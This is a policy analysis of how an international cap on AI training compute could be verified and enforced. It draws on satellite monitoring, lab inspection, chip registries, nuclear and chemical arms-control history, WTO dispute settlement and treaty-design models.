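Satellite images reliably identify data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment, so images alone could be used to verify compliance with only the highest of these caps. Compliance with a lower cap has to be checked with chip records and inspections.

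At the highest cap, other governments could start asking questions before any training began, because a new site of that size takes months to build. A training run in an existing data centre gives no such warning. The 90-day register updates in MIRI's draft would leave about a month to respond to a four-month run before it ended, even if the first update revealed it. Monitors inside the building could raise the alarm within days.

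### Inspectors now or technology later

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a Washington think tank, counts more than 1,300 signatories. A week later, in the AI Frontiers article *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) argued that most of the necessary tools already exist. They proposed "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would each work inside the other country's AI companies.

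The inspectors would have physical access to offices and data centres. They could also read, but not alter, staff messages, work logs, code and records of how the company used its chips. Companies already collect most of this information for their own purposes. Inspectors could start with the jobs that used the most computing power and ask what each was for. AI systems could search the logs for anything that needed a closer look.

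This would make quite detailed rules enforceable. For instance, inspectors could limit how long AI agents worked on research unsupervised, or measure how much a model improved during the last stages of training and block its release if it had improved too much. Choussat and Khoja think such inspection could support a slowdown for many years while engineers developed less intrusive methods.

Some proponents of inspection acknowledge that it would expose trade secrets, but argue that it would make little difference because rivals can already steal most of them through hacking, bribery or hiring away staff. That may be true of a company's training methods. It is less convincing for a data centre that also serves an army or an intelligence agency. Inspectors also learn more than thieves, and more reliably, because they have a right to ask questions.

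Daley worries that someone who checks how a data centre uses its chips may also learn how fast a country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Better AI increases this risk, because a government can store harmless-looking records and analyse them years later with tools that did not exist when it collected them. He draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think arms control is rare because the access that reassures a rival can also show it where to strike.

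Daley describes a loop in which fear of spying leads a government to restrict access, leaving its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use this uncertainty to demand more access, which revives the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology does not necessarily break the loop, since it may improve spying as much as verification. Daley proposes designing each channel so that the inspected side can verify what information leaves the site. Harack adds that both sides can examine a computer program line by line to make sure it retains nothing, whereas a human inspector will remember what they saw.

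Most of these writers agree about the state of the technology. Choussat and Khoja accept that tools for checking computations in secret are not yet robust against a determined government, and Scher and Thiergart agree that access can often make up for missing technology. They differ over whether governments would ever grant that access. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) take no side and treat oversight by people, mathematical proof and monitored infrastructure as complementary. They say more research and testing are needed to find arrangements both governments could accept.

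Some verification is therefore possible today, but only by crude methods. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a pause on training agreed now would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen. The more expert sources seem to support this conclusion. Two sufficiently frightened governments could start with shutdowns or whole-lab inspection, but governments that wanted to keep both their AI industries and their secrets would have to wait several years for better tools.

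Whole-lab inspection also covers only the labs that inspectors know about. Choussat and Khoja propose finding others by auditing chip makers' sales, with satellite images and electricity records as a further check. This should work well for new chips. About a million older chips may remain untraced, and the two governments would have to decide how much uncertainty about them to accept.

### Three inspections or seven

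In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Daley recounts that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, while the United States asked for seven. They also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and the talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

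A simple calculation shows how much difference seven visits might have made compared with three. Suppose instruments recorded twenty suspicious tremors in a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose which to visit at random. They would have a 15 per cent chance of finding the test with three visits and a 35 per cent chance with seven. If three of the twenty were tests, the chance of finding at least one would be 40 per cent with three visits and 75 per cent with seven. The figure of twenty is invented, and real inspectors would have chosen better than at random.

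Seismologists could have improved these estimates, but which one was good enough depended on how much damage one secret test would do, how much the Soviet Union feared spying, and what the US Senate would accept. Daley relies on Nancy Gallagher, a historian of nuclear verification, who found that people on both sides of the American debate chose the technical assumptions that suited them. Opponents of a ban treated any remaining chance of a secret test as disqualifying. Supporters stressed how difficult such a test would be and the consequences of being caught.

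By 1987 the two governments were willing to accept far more. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and it let each side station up to thirty inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants for thirteen years. The American inspectors went to a plant in Votkinsk, Russia, that had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages, so a satellite image of a closed canister could not show which one was inside.

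The inspectors did not need full access to the factory. They watched the exits, measured vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and used an imaging machine to look inside the canisters. They could also have eight canisters a year opened. Negotiators had bargained over that number, as they had over the three and the seven, but this time they reached an agreement. Soviet inspectors monitored a plant at Magna, Utah, in a similar way, and the arrangement lasted its full term, until 2001.

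Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Ronald Reagan, defended the treaty to senators in 1988 by arguing that verification was good enough if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the Soviet Union the benefit. Under this standard, militarily insignificant violations could go undetected. For a compute cap, this would mean worrying less about a run slightly over the limit than about one large enough to put a country ahead.

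Without such warning, the response to a later alleged violation of the treaty took years. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile, and American officials dated the first flight tests to the late 2000s. The factory inspections had ended years earlier and were never meant to cover that missile. The United States left the treaty in 2019, roughly a decade after the tests began.

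Gate monitoring might suit chip factories because there are so few of them. Scher and Thiergart cite START, a later nuclear treaty that kept American inspectors at Votkinsk until 2009, as a precedent for monitoring the gates of data centres too. But inspectors at Votkinsk were looking for one large forbidden object, whereas AI chips are small and nearly all lawful, so inspectors would have to count them and follow them to their destination. The United States and the Soviet Union could also each open a plant of their own to inspectors. Most advanced chip factories are in Taiwan, so an American-Chinese agreement would depend on a third government that China does not recognise.

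Daley writes that negotiators of an AI treaty would have to settle how large an undeclared run the monitors must be able to detect, how likely they must be to detect it, and how quickly. He recommends that experts from both sides test monitoring methods together before governments commit themselves to positions. Scientists spent two decades doing this for nuclear tests, and their methods later went into the comprehensive test ban treaty of 1996.

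### Cheaper training

An AI agreement would not have two decades, because the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling. MIRI's researchers cite a threefold drop each year. At that rate, a model that took 100,000 chips to train in 2026 would take about 10,000 in early 2029 and about 1,000 two years later. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's figures from July 2026, the limit of reliable satellite detection is around 10,000 chips. Satellites would therefore be a dependable check on that model for only a little over two years, or for one year if the requirement fell tenfold annually.

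The number of places to check would also grow. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 100 kilowatts. Most of them have nothing to do with training AI. Inspectors who could visit every large site in a year would still have to choose which small ones to visit, much as inspectors in 1963 would have had to choose which tremors to investigate.

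Chip tracking should hold up better as dangerous runs need fewer chips. A registry follows each chip from the factory, so it works much the same whether a run needs a thousand chips or a hundred thousand, although complete records matter more as the number falls. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that controls on new chips and known data centres can still work as the threshold falls, and that the search for unknown sites will fail first. This is a reason to start a registry early, even if governments haven't agreed on a cap, because chips registered at the factory won't have to be searched for later.

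Better algorithms would weaken a fixed cap on training compute even if detection were perfect. Daley adds that some models gain ability by computing for longer when they answer a question, without new training. He therefore thinks training compute is reasonable to monitor for now but not permanently.

One alternative is to measure the model itself. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, November 2026) describes Jakub Pachocki's proposal to use perplexity to coordinate a slowdown. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that, on average, the model's uncertainty about the next word is equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely words. A limit set on a measure like this would not loosen automatically as training became cheaper. But inspectors would need to know that the model existed and have permission to test it.

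## Whether disputes with powerful states can be settled and penalties applied

Suppose inspectors find a training run above a compute cap, and the United States or China is responsible. Enforcing the cap then means establishing the facts in a form that other governments accept, deciding whether they amount to a breach, and penalizing it. International bodies have tried to do this to states much stronger than themselves in disputes over trade, nuclear weapons and chemical weapons. Powerful states have rarely stopped the fact-finding altogether, but they have often prevented a final ruling or a penalty.

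### How a trade dispute works

From 1995 to 2019 the World Trade Organization (WTO) ran probably the strongest system for judging states that both the United States and China have accepted. A case goes through six steps:

1. The complaining government asks for consultations. If they fail within 60 days, it can request a panel.
2. The accused government can refuse the first request. At the next meeting the WTO sets up a panel, usually of three experts, unless every member objects, including the complainant.
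3. The panel establishes the facts, applies the trade agreements to them and issues a report. Either side can appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats and needs three members to hear a case.
4. The members adopt the result unless they all vote against it. Only then does it bind the parties.
5. The loser gets a reasonable period to comply, normally no more than 15 months.
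6. If it doesn't comply, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate. Arbitrators set the limit if the loser disputes the amount.

Brazil has requested a panel, the second step in a WTO dispute, in a new case against the United States. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) describes two extra American duties on Brazilian goods, one of 25 per cent and one of 12.5 per cent, with some exemptions. Consultations in September 2026 failed, and on 24 November the United States refused a panel, which it can't do a second time.

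Until 2019, governments that lost trade disputes usually eventually changed the offending measure. Trade lawyers often put the compliance rate at around 90 per cent, although the figure depends on how one counts late and partial compliance.

The United States lost many cases, and its response depended partly on how much economic harm the winner could threaten. In November 2003 the Appellate Body ruled against American steel tariffs, and the European Union had duties ready on about $2.2 billion of American goods. President George W. Bush lifted the tariffs within a month. Brazil won a case over cotton subsidies, and from 2010 the US government paid $147 million a year to support Brazilian cotton growers in return for Brazil not retaliating. Antigua and Barbuda, with about 100,000 people, won a case over online gambling in 2005. Arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year,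 but blocking American imports would have hurt its own consumers far more than the United States. Antigua instead obtained permission to suspend American copyrights, which it has apparently never used.

Retaliation also covers only the period after the deadline for compliance, so a violator faces no penalty for the harm it did while the case was running. This is tolerable for a tariff that lasts for years, but a four-month training run would be over before a panel had heard any evidence.

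### Appeals into the void

WTO members appoint the Appellate Body by consensus, so any one of them can block an appointment. The Obama administration blocked the reappointment of one member in 2016, and the Trump administration blocked every appointment from 2017. In December 2019 the Appellate Body fell below the three members it needed to hear an appeal. The last member's term ended a year later.

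METI, Japan's trade ministry, lists five American complaints about the WTO's Appellate Body: that it missed its 90-day deadline, let members finish cases after their terms had ended, ruled on issues it did not need to decide, reviewed the meaning of domestic laws and treated its own reports as precedent. Other governments shared some of these concerns, and a draft decision in 2019 would have addressed most of them, but the United States did not accept it. At the November 2026 meeting, Colombia, speaking for 132 members, presented the group's 102nd proposal to fill the Appellate Body's vacancies. The United States refused again, citing 56 examples from 2000 to 2019 of rulings that it believes created new rights and obligations.

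The vacancies let a government that loses stop the ruling from becoming binding. Members can't adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, and an appeal to an empty court stays pending indefinitely. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void".

In March 2024 China requested WTO consultations over American clean energy subsidies, which gave larger tax credits to projects that used American-made parts. In January 2026 a panel found that these bonus credits broke three WTO agreements. ARY News' *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies* reports that the panel recommended the United States withdraw them by 1 October 2026. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, called the ruling "absurd", according to The Daily Star's *US appeals WTO ruling in dispute by China over clean energy subsidies*. On 24 February the United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate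 Body. At the same meeting, the United States blocked appointments to that body for the 95th time, according to Kanth (2026), *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*. Because the appeal went to a body that does not function, the October deadline had no legal force.

Governments that had no part in the United States' blockage of the Appellate Body have also used it to avoid rulings against them. The encyclopaedia article *Appellate Body* counts 32 panel rulings appealed "into the void" by April 2025, meaning to a body with no members left to hear them. Eleven were in cases against the United States, and the other 21 were in cases against other members.

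### An appeal court for those who want one

In April 2020 nineteen members announced a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* explains that participants promise to arbitrate appeals in disputes among themselves for as long as the Appellate Body cannot hear them. The arrangement relies on an article of the WTO's existing rules, reproduced in Grespan's lecture slides. The parties must agree to abide by the award, and the ordinary rules on compliance and retaliation then apply to it, so all six steps work again among the participants.

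The European Commission's *Multilateral trading order strengthened as UK joins interim appeals system* (2025) reports that by June 2025 the interim appeals arrangement covered 57 WTO members (counting each EU country separately) and 57.6 per cent of world trade. China, Japan, Brazil and the United Kingdom take part, but the United States does not.

Arbitrators have issued few awards. The first, in 2022, concerned Colombian duties on frozen chips from Europe. Pauwelyn (2023), in *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)*, suggests that the arrangement may also have encouraged governments to settle, since the loser can no longer escape a ruling by appealing. The second award, in July 2025, is more relevant to AI because it settled a technology dispute with a powerful state. China had agreed in advance to be judged by people it could not veto. The European Union complained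 about Chinese courts that ordered patent holders not to sue in other countries, and the arbitrators largely sided with the EU.

The original court is unlikely to return soon. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect it to remain inactive for years. Trade ministers meeting in Cameroon in March 2026 reduced dispute settlement reform to a "footnote", according to Lari-Williams (2026) in *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems*.

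### From the nuclear inspectors to the Security Council

Unlike any trade body, the UN Security Council can order every UN member to impose sanctions. Nuclear cases reach it through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors report to the agency's director general, and its 35-state Board of Governors votes on whether a country has broken its safeguards agreement, which sets out what the inspectors may check. No state has a veto on the Board. If the Board finds a breach, it can report the country to the Security Council. The Council needs nine of its fifteen votes to act, and Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States can each veto a decision.

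North Korea was the first hard case. In 1992 inspectors compared samples with the country's declaration and concluded that it had probably produced more plutonium than it admitted. They asked to see two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. The Board treated the refusal as non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council in April 1993. The Council urged North Korea to cooperate, with China abstaining, but imposed no penalty. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme from 1994 until the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors and announced it was leaving the non-proliferation treaty, and the Board reported it again in February 2003. The Council did not impose broad sanctions until October 2006, five days after the first North Korean nuclear test and thirteen years after the first referral.

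China and Russia voted for several further rounds of sanctions up to 2017. In May 2022 they vetoed another round. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that reported on how countries were evading the sanctions. Later that year, eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team. The sanctions remain in force because repealing them would take a new resolution, which the United States could veto.

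The Council moved much faster with Iran. The Board reported Iran to it in February 2006, with Russian and Chinese support, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes the series of resolutions that followed, which the Council suspended under the 2015 nuclear deal.

The negotiators of that deal got around the veto with a procedure known as snapback. Any participant could complain that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore the sanctions but not to block them. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. But Russia and China, Iran's two most powerful partners, declared the step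 invalid, so they do not accept that they have to apply the sanctions.

In the meantime the inspectors lost much of their access. The Board found Iran non-compliant on 12 June 2025, according to the Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined the attacks later that month, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. Iran has since allowed visits to some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr reactor, but not to the bombed ones. Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Board demanded access and an account of Iran's near weapons-grade uranium, but did not make a referral.

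On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Iran's ambassador said that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", and Russia and China joined Iran in stating that the referral had no legal basis. The Arms Control Association thinks the Council is unlikely to act.

The Board could still reach a decision over the objections of two great powers, but unlike in 2006, the Council probably can't add a penalty. The inspectors also know less than they did before the attacks. An AI agreement that let states bomb a suspected data centre would risk the same result, because the host would then have a reason, or at least an excuse, to keep inspectors out of its other data centres.

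### How far the veto reaches

Iran and North Korea are not great powers, but great powers have protected them. A permanent member of the Security Council, such as the United States or China, wouldn't need a protector because it could legally veto a penalty against itself. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions.

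In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by mining Nicaragua's harbours and supporting rebels there, and that it owed reparation. The United States rejected the ruling and vetoed Security Council resolutions calling on it to comply. In 2016 an arbitration tribunal rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea. China, which had refused to take part in the case, called the award void and kept its ships where they were, without having to use a veto.

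Since 2022 the UN General Assembly has held a debate after every veto. A permanent member then has to explain itself in public, which is awkward but does it little harm. The Assembly can recommend sanctions but can't order them.

### Chemical weapons in Syria

In August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed more than a thousand people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Under the threat of American military action, the United States and Russia then agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons (Arms Control Association, 2021). The Security Council unanimously endorsed the plan, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and inspectors supervised the destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. For a few months, fact-finding, law and the threat of force all supported the same goal, with impressive results.

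They were also incomplete. Syrian forces kept using chemical weapons, and a joint investigation by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) began naming those responsible. In 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions on Syria, and Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigation.

In June 2018, the convention's other parties voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW, where no state has a veto, identify perpetrators itself. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* reports that in April 2020 the team set up to do this found reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once in attacks on Al-Lataminah in March 2017. The OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare what it was hiding. When Syria did not comply, the parties suspended its rights to vote, stand for election to the Executive Council and hold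 office in the organisation.

This was an achievement in fact-finding and law, but the penalty was very small. President Bashar al-Assad's government neither disclosed the weapons nor cooperated with the investigators. Syria began cooperating only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. By March 2026, according to Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026), inspectors had visited more than 20 sites and collected over 6,000 documents. In June the new government amended the old declaration to add missing weapons and sites. In July the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, although 19 of the 26 problems with its declaration were unresolved. Inspectors later verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports.

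The convention's strongest tool is the challenge inspection, which an accused state can't refuse. No party requested one between 1997, when the convention took effect, and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). States have preferred to ask for improvised missions, which the OPCW has carried out in Syria, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere. The law review article *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in 2018 instead of launching air strikes.

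The OPCW doesn't explain why governments hold back from requesting inspections. They may fear that inspectors will find nothing, that they will have to reveal their own intelligence sources, or that the accused state will request an inspection in return. The OPCW can't start an investigation itself, and its readiness depends on paperwork that many states have neglected. By May 2025, 51 of the 193 parties had not named an airport or other entry point for inspectors, and 107 had not provided radio frequencies.

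Russia's case is harder still, because it is both a great power and the accused. The UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* counts more than 10,000 breaches that Ukraine has reported since 2022. Three OPCW reports confirmed that someone had used toxic chemicals at the front, but did not identify who. OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records that five European states used a milder procedure in March 2026 and formally asked Russia for clarification. Russia replied in eight days, and France followed up with a letter in May. The parties have imposed one small penalty, by not re-electing Russia to the Executive Council in 2023.

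### What survived

| Case | Finding facts | Deciding the legal question | Imposing costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade rulings against the United States since 2019 | Panels still investigate and report | No binding ruling if the United States appeals | None |
| North Korea | No inspectors, but outside monitoring continues | The IAEA Board found breaches in 1993 and 2003 | UN sanctions from 2006, but no new ones since 2017 |
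| Iran in 2026 | No access to the bombed sites | The Board outvoted Russia and China | Old sanctions back in force, but Russia and China reject them |
| Syria under Assad | Continued in a new body after a veto | OPCW members found a breach by vote | Lost its voting rights |
| Russia in Ukraine | Chemicals confirmed, user not named | No finding | Lost a seat on the OPCW's Council |

Fact-finding usually continued despite opposition from great powers, and when inspectors lost access, it was because the accused state shut them out. Legal findings survived wherever a majority could make them. Penalties were the least likely to survive, though the sanctions on North Korea lasted because they were already in place when China and Russia stopped supporting them.

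The joint investigation in Syria, the expert panel on North Korea and the Appellate Body all stopped working because their mandates or their members' terms ran out and a single state could block renewal. An AI treaty could reduce this risk by giving its inspectors a permanent mandate and letting officials stay in post until a majority chose their successors. A powerful state could still leave the treaty, but it would have to do so openly.

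### Whether a judgment matters without force

One view is that a ruling changes behaviour even if nobody can enforce it. The Arms Control Association's *The OPCW Is More Necessary Than Ever* observes that no government that used chemical weapons in recent years has admitted it, because the taboo is so strong. In trade law, IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* finds that panels still treat the Appellate Body's old decisions as authoritative. Either China or Türkiye could block the panel report in their electric vehicle dispute by appealing to the Appellate Body, which no longer functions, but in November they asked for more time to reach a settlement.

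A judgment can also be acted on later, when political conditions improve. In its amended declaration of 2026, Syria confirmed what OPCW staff had reported for years, and the investigators' evidence is available for criminal trials.

The opposite view is that judgments without penalties mostly bind weak states. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) concludes from the clean energy case that the members most eager to restrain other countries' subsidies can run prohibited subsidies themselves "without meaningful consequence". CSIS's *Reviving Chemical Weapons Accountability in a Multipolar World* describes the norm against chemical weapons as weakening while Syria, Russia and Iran test what they can get away with. Denial is also a poor substitute for compliance, because a government that secretly used sarin and lied about it still gained whatever military benefit it brought.

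The second view seems closer to the truth for a serious breach of a compute cap. Rulings not backed by force have worked best when the loser had little to gain from the violation and wanted to keep trading with the winner. A state that had trained a model it thought decisive would have much more to gain. A ruling could still make joint sanctions easier to organise, as Thompson argued, but some governments would have to be able to impose them.

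### Who could penalise the United States or China

Restricting chip sales is the most obvious penalty, because it directly limits the violator's ability to train and run AI models. The Netherlands makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korea makes much of their memory. Together with the United States, these countries could badly hurt China's AI industry. However, the United States has restricted sales to China since 2022, so much of this threat has already been carried out. A treaty could restore the threat by lifting some restrictions and reimposing them after a breach, although China would keep any chips delivered in the meantime.

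The United States buys most of its advanced chips from Taiwan, so the same suppliers could in theory cut it off. They seem very unlikely to do so, because Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military support and the Dutch machines contain American parts.

China can hurt the United States without help from other countries. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. Within weeks, and without a court ruling, the two governments agreed to a truce in which China suspended the new controls for a year and the United States suspended an extension of its own export restrictions. The most credible penalty against either country is probably one that the other imposes, but it risks escalation and involves no impartial finding.

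Other countries could offer or refuse access to their markets. The EU can already order an AI company to withdraw a model. Joint tariffs would cost the United States more than separate ones. But penalties on the scale that trade law allows would be small relative to the industry. The largest retaliation the WTO has authorised was $7.5 billion a year, for the United States against the EU in 2019 over subsidies to Airbus. In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on capital investment, much of it for AI. Military projects and models that companies keep for internal use also have no export market to lose.

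The accused state might also plead national security. The WTO's rules let a member take any action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including an emergency in international relations. The United States maintains that no panel can review such a claim. A panel rejected that position in 2022 in a dispute over American steel tariffs, and the United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. If an AI treaty copied this clause, either power could use it to excuse almost any training run.

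The remaining option is for the parties to suspend the violator's benefits together, and the snapback procedure suggests how to stop the accused state from blocking this. Suppose the parties to a compute cap license chip exports to one another. If inspectors reported a breach, the violator's licences would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's council voted to keep them. MIRI's draft agreement lets the United States or China veto a council finding against itself, but under this procedure the accused state could only veto the decision to keep its own licences.

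A state could respond by keeping the inspectors out, so that they had no breach to report. The IAEA Board dealt with this in the North Korean case by counting the refusal of access as a violation. An AI treaty could do the same, and nobody would need to prove what was inside the building. But the licences would still lapse only if the exporting countries stopped the shipments. When the sanctions on Iran returned in 2025, Russia and China denied that they were back in force. If the United States were the violator, Taiwan would have to decide whether to obey the treaty or keep supplying its main protector.

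## Whether states will join agreements that can penalise them

The United States could avoid any penalty, and spare Taiwan that choice, by never joining the treaty. China could also stay out. Strong enforcement may therefore keep out the states whose conduct matters most, so negotiators have to weigh tougher rules against having fewer members.

### Why states leave out courts and inspectors

States often sign non-binding texts, most international agreements have no mandatory dispute settlement, and monitoring is frequently weak or missing. *The Design of International Agreements* (Guzman, 2003) identifies binding text, mandatory dispute settlement and monitoring as ways to make a state's promise more credible. It is surprising that states so often leave them out, because firms that sign an important contract usually want a court to be able to enforce it, so that each can rely on the other's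 promise. International law offers states much less enforcement, so one might expect them to use every available substitute.

Guzman's explanation is that international sanctions destroy value. A firm that breaks a contract pays damages to the other firm, so the two together lose only legal fees. A state that breaks a treaty loses reputation or suffers retaliation, but its victim gains little from either, and retaliation usually harms the victim too. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, call this the loss avoidance theory. Tougher commitments deter some violations but increase the parties' combined loss from the rest, and states choose soft law when the second effect is larger.

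A hypothetical example illustrates the trade-off. Two states see a 30 per cent chance that one of them will break their agreement. Together they would lose 10 from a violation and another 2 from the damage to reputation, so their expected loss is 3.6. A tribunal would cut the chance of a violation to 20 per cent, but the pair would then lose 20 from rulings and retaliation instead of 2 from damage to reputation. Their expected loss would rise to 6. They would want the tribunal only if it cut the chance of a violation below 12 per cent.

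But if a violation would cause the pair a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is about 301 without the tribunal and 204 with it. Governments that expect a breach of a compute cap to end in catastrophe should therefore want strong enforcement, while those that see it as an ordinary commercial dispute might not.

States could avoid the waste by paying one another damages, but Guzman observes that they almost never agree to do so. He suggests they may think that damages deter poorly, are too easy to ignore, or are politically awkward to pay or accept.

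Guzman and Meyer offer another explanation, which fits AI rather well. States may prefer soft law when they doubt that today's rule will still make sense later, because a state can then depart from an outdated rule with few consequences and push the others to change it. A training limit that becomes less effective every year as algorithms improve is such a rule. However, a state that simply wants to cheat can use the same freedom.

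Soft commitments can also hold between rivals for a time. The United States never ratified its 1979 arms treaty with the Soviet Union, but the Reagan administration said it would follow the terms as long as the Soviets did, and both did for several years. Compliance was probably easier because the treaty allowed large increases in nuclear weapons.

### How many treaties contain penalties

Penalty clauses appear in a minority of international agreements, but they are not rare. Koremenos (2012), in *What's Left Out and Why?*, examined a random sample of 234 agreements registered with the United Nations.

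| Subject | Agreements | With punishment provisions | With assistance for struggling parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 103 | 47 (46%) | 1 |
| Human rights | 41 | 18 (44%) | 1 |
| Security | 47 | 8 (17%) | 1 |
| Environment | 43 | 4 (9%) | 3 |
| All | 234 | 77 (33%) | 6 |

The last column fits poorly with the managerial school's reliance on assistance, though Koremenos accepts that states may arrange help informally. The count of punishments is generous because it includes treaties, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, that only let a party complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

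States that break a treaty may be punished even if it has no penalty clause. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty has no punishment provisions, although states have strong reasons to cheat on it. Koremenos argues that negotiators of such treaties leave punishment out on purpose, to stay flexible or hold a varied group together, and that everyone understands violators may still be punished. She cites the political scientist Randall Stone, who concluded that informal arrangements mainly serve powerful states, whereas formal rules tend to protect weak ones. A compute cap without a penalty clause might therefore attract the United States and China more easily, and each could still punish smaller countries when it chose to.

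Because the sample contains only agreements that states concluded, it can't tell us how many tougher ones failed in negotiation.

### Joining and obeying

A state decides whether to join a treaty and then whether to obey it. A simple model keeps the two decisions apart. Membership is worth v to a state, obeying costs c, secret cheating brings an extra gain g, and hiding it costs k. The penalty is F. A cheat suffers it with probability p, and an honest member suffers it by mistake with probability w. Staying out is worth 0, and the other two options are worth:

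- Join and obey: v − c − wF
- Join and cheat: v + g − k − pF

A member does better by obeying than by cheating when (p − w)F > g + c − k. A state does better by joining and obeying than by staying out when v − c > wF. The penalty, F, must therefore be high enough to deter members from cheating but low enough that honest states still join. The table uses v = 50, c = 20, g = 35 and k = 10.

| Chance of penalising a cheat (p) | Chance of penalising an honest member (w) | Smallest penalty that deters cheating | Largest penalty honest states accept |
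|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 100 | 600 |
| 75% | 5% | 64 | 600 |
| 25% | 5% | 225 | 600 |
| 50% | 15% | 129 | 200 |
| 25% | 15% | 450 | 200 |

Better detection deters cheating without discouraging states from joining, because it lowers the minimum penalty needed but not the maximum that honest states will risk. A larger penalty also deters cheating, but it makes membership riskier for honest states. In the last row, no penalty works because the minimum exceeds the maximum.

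Inspectors who can detect violations may also learn secrets, which makes complying less attractive to states. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

A country that leads in AI may also do very well outside the treaty. If it could get 25 there, the largest penalty it would accept in the first row would fall from 600 to 100, which is also the smallest penalty that would deter it from cheating.

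Honest governments may fear deserved penalties as well as mistaken ones. A government will consider even a small chance that an emergency would force it to break the rule when deciding whether to join. If that chance added five percentage points to its risk of being penalised, the maximum in the first row would halve to 300.

### Kyoto and Paris

Climate agreements are the best-known comparison. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave 37 industrialised countries and the European Union binding emission targets for 2008 to 2012. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30 per cent in the next period, and lost the right to sell emission permits.

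Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to cut emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but by 2009 they were about 17 per cent above it. Its government estimated that complying would cost around 14 billion Canadian dollars, mostly for foreign credits, and gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011. The withdrawal took effect sixteen days before the first commitment period ended, so Canada never faced the penalty for missing its target.

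The penalty was badly designed because it applied to the next period's target, which a country could refuse to accept. Japan and Russia stayed in the protocol but refused new targets. Suspending the right to sell permits worked better against states that wanted to trade. Greece lost that right in 2008 over its poor emissions reporting and regained it within months, after improving its system.

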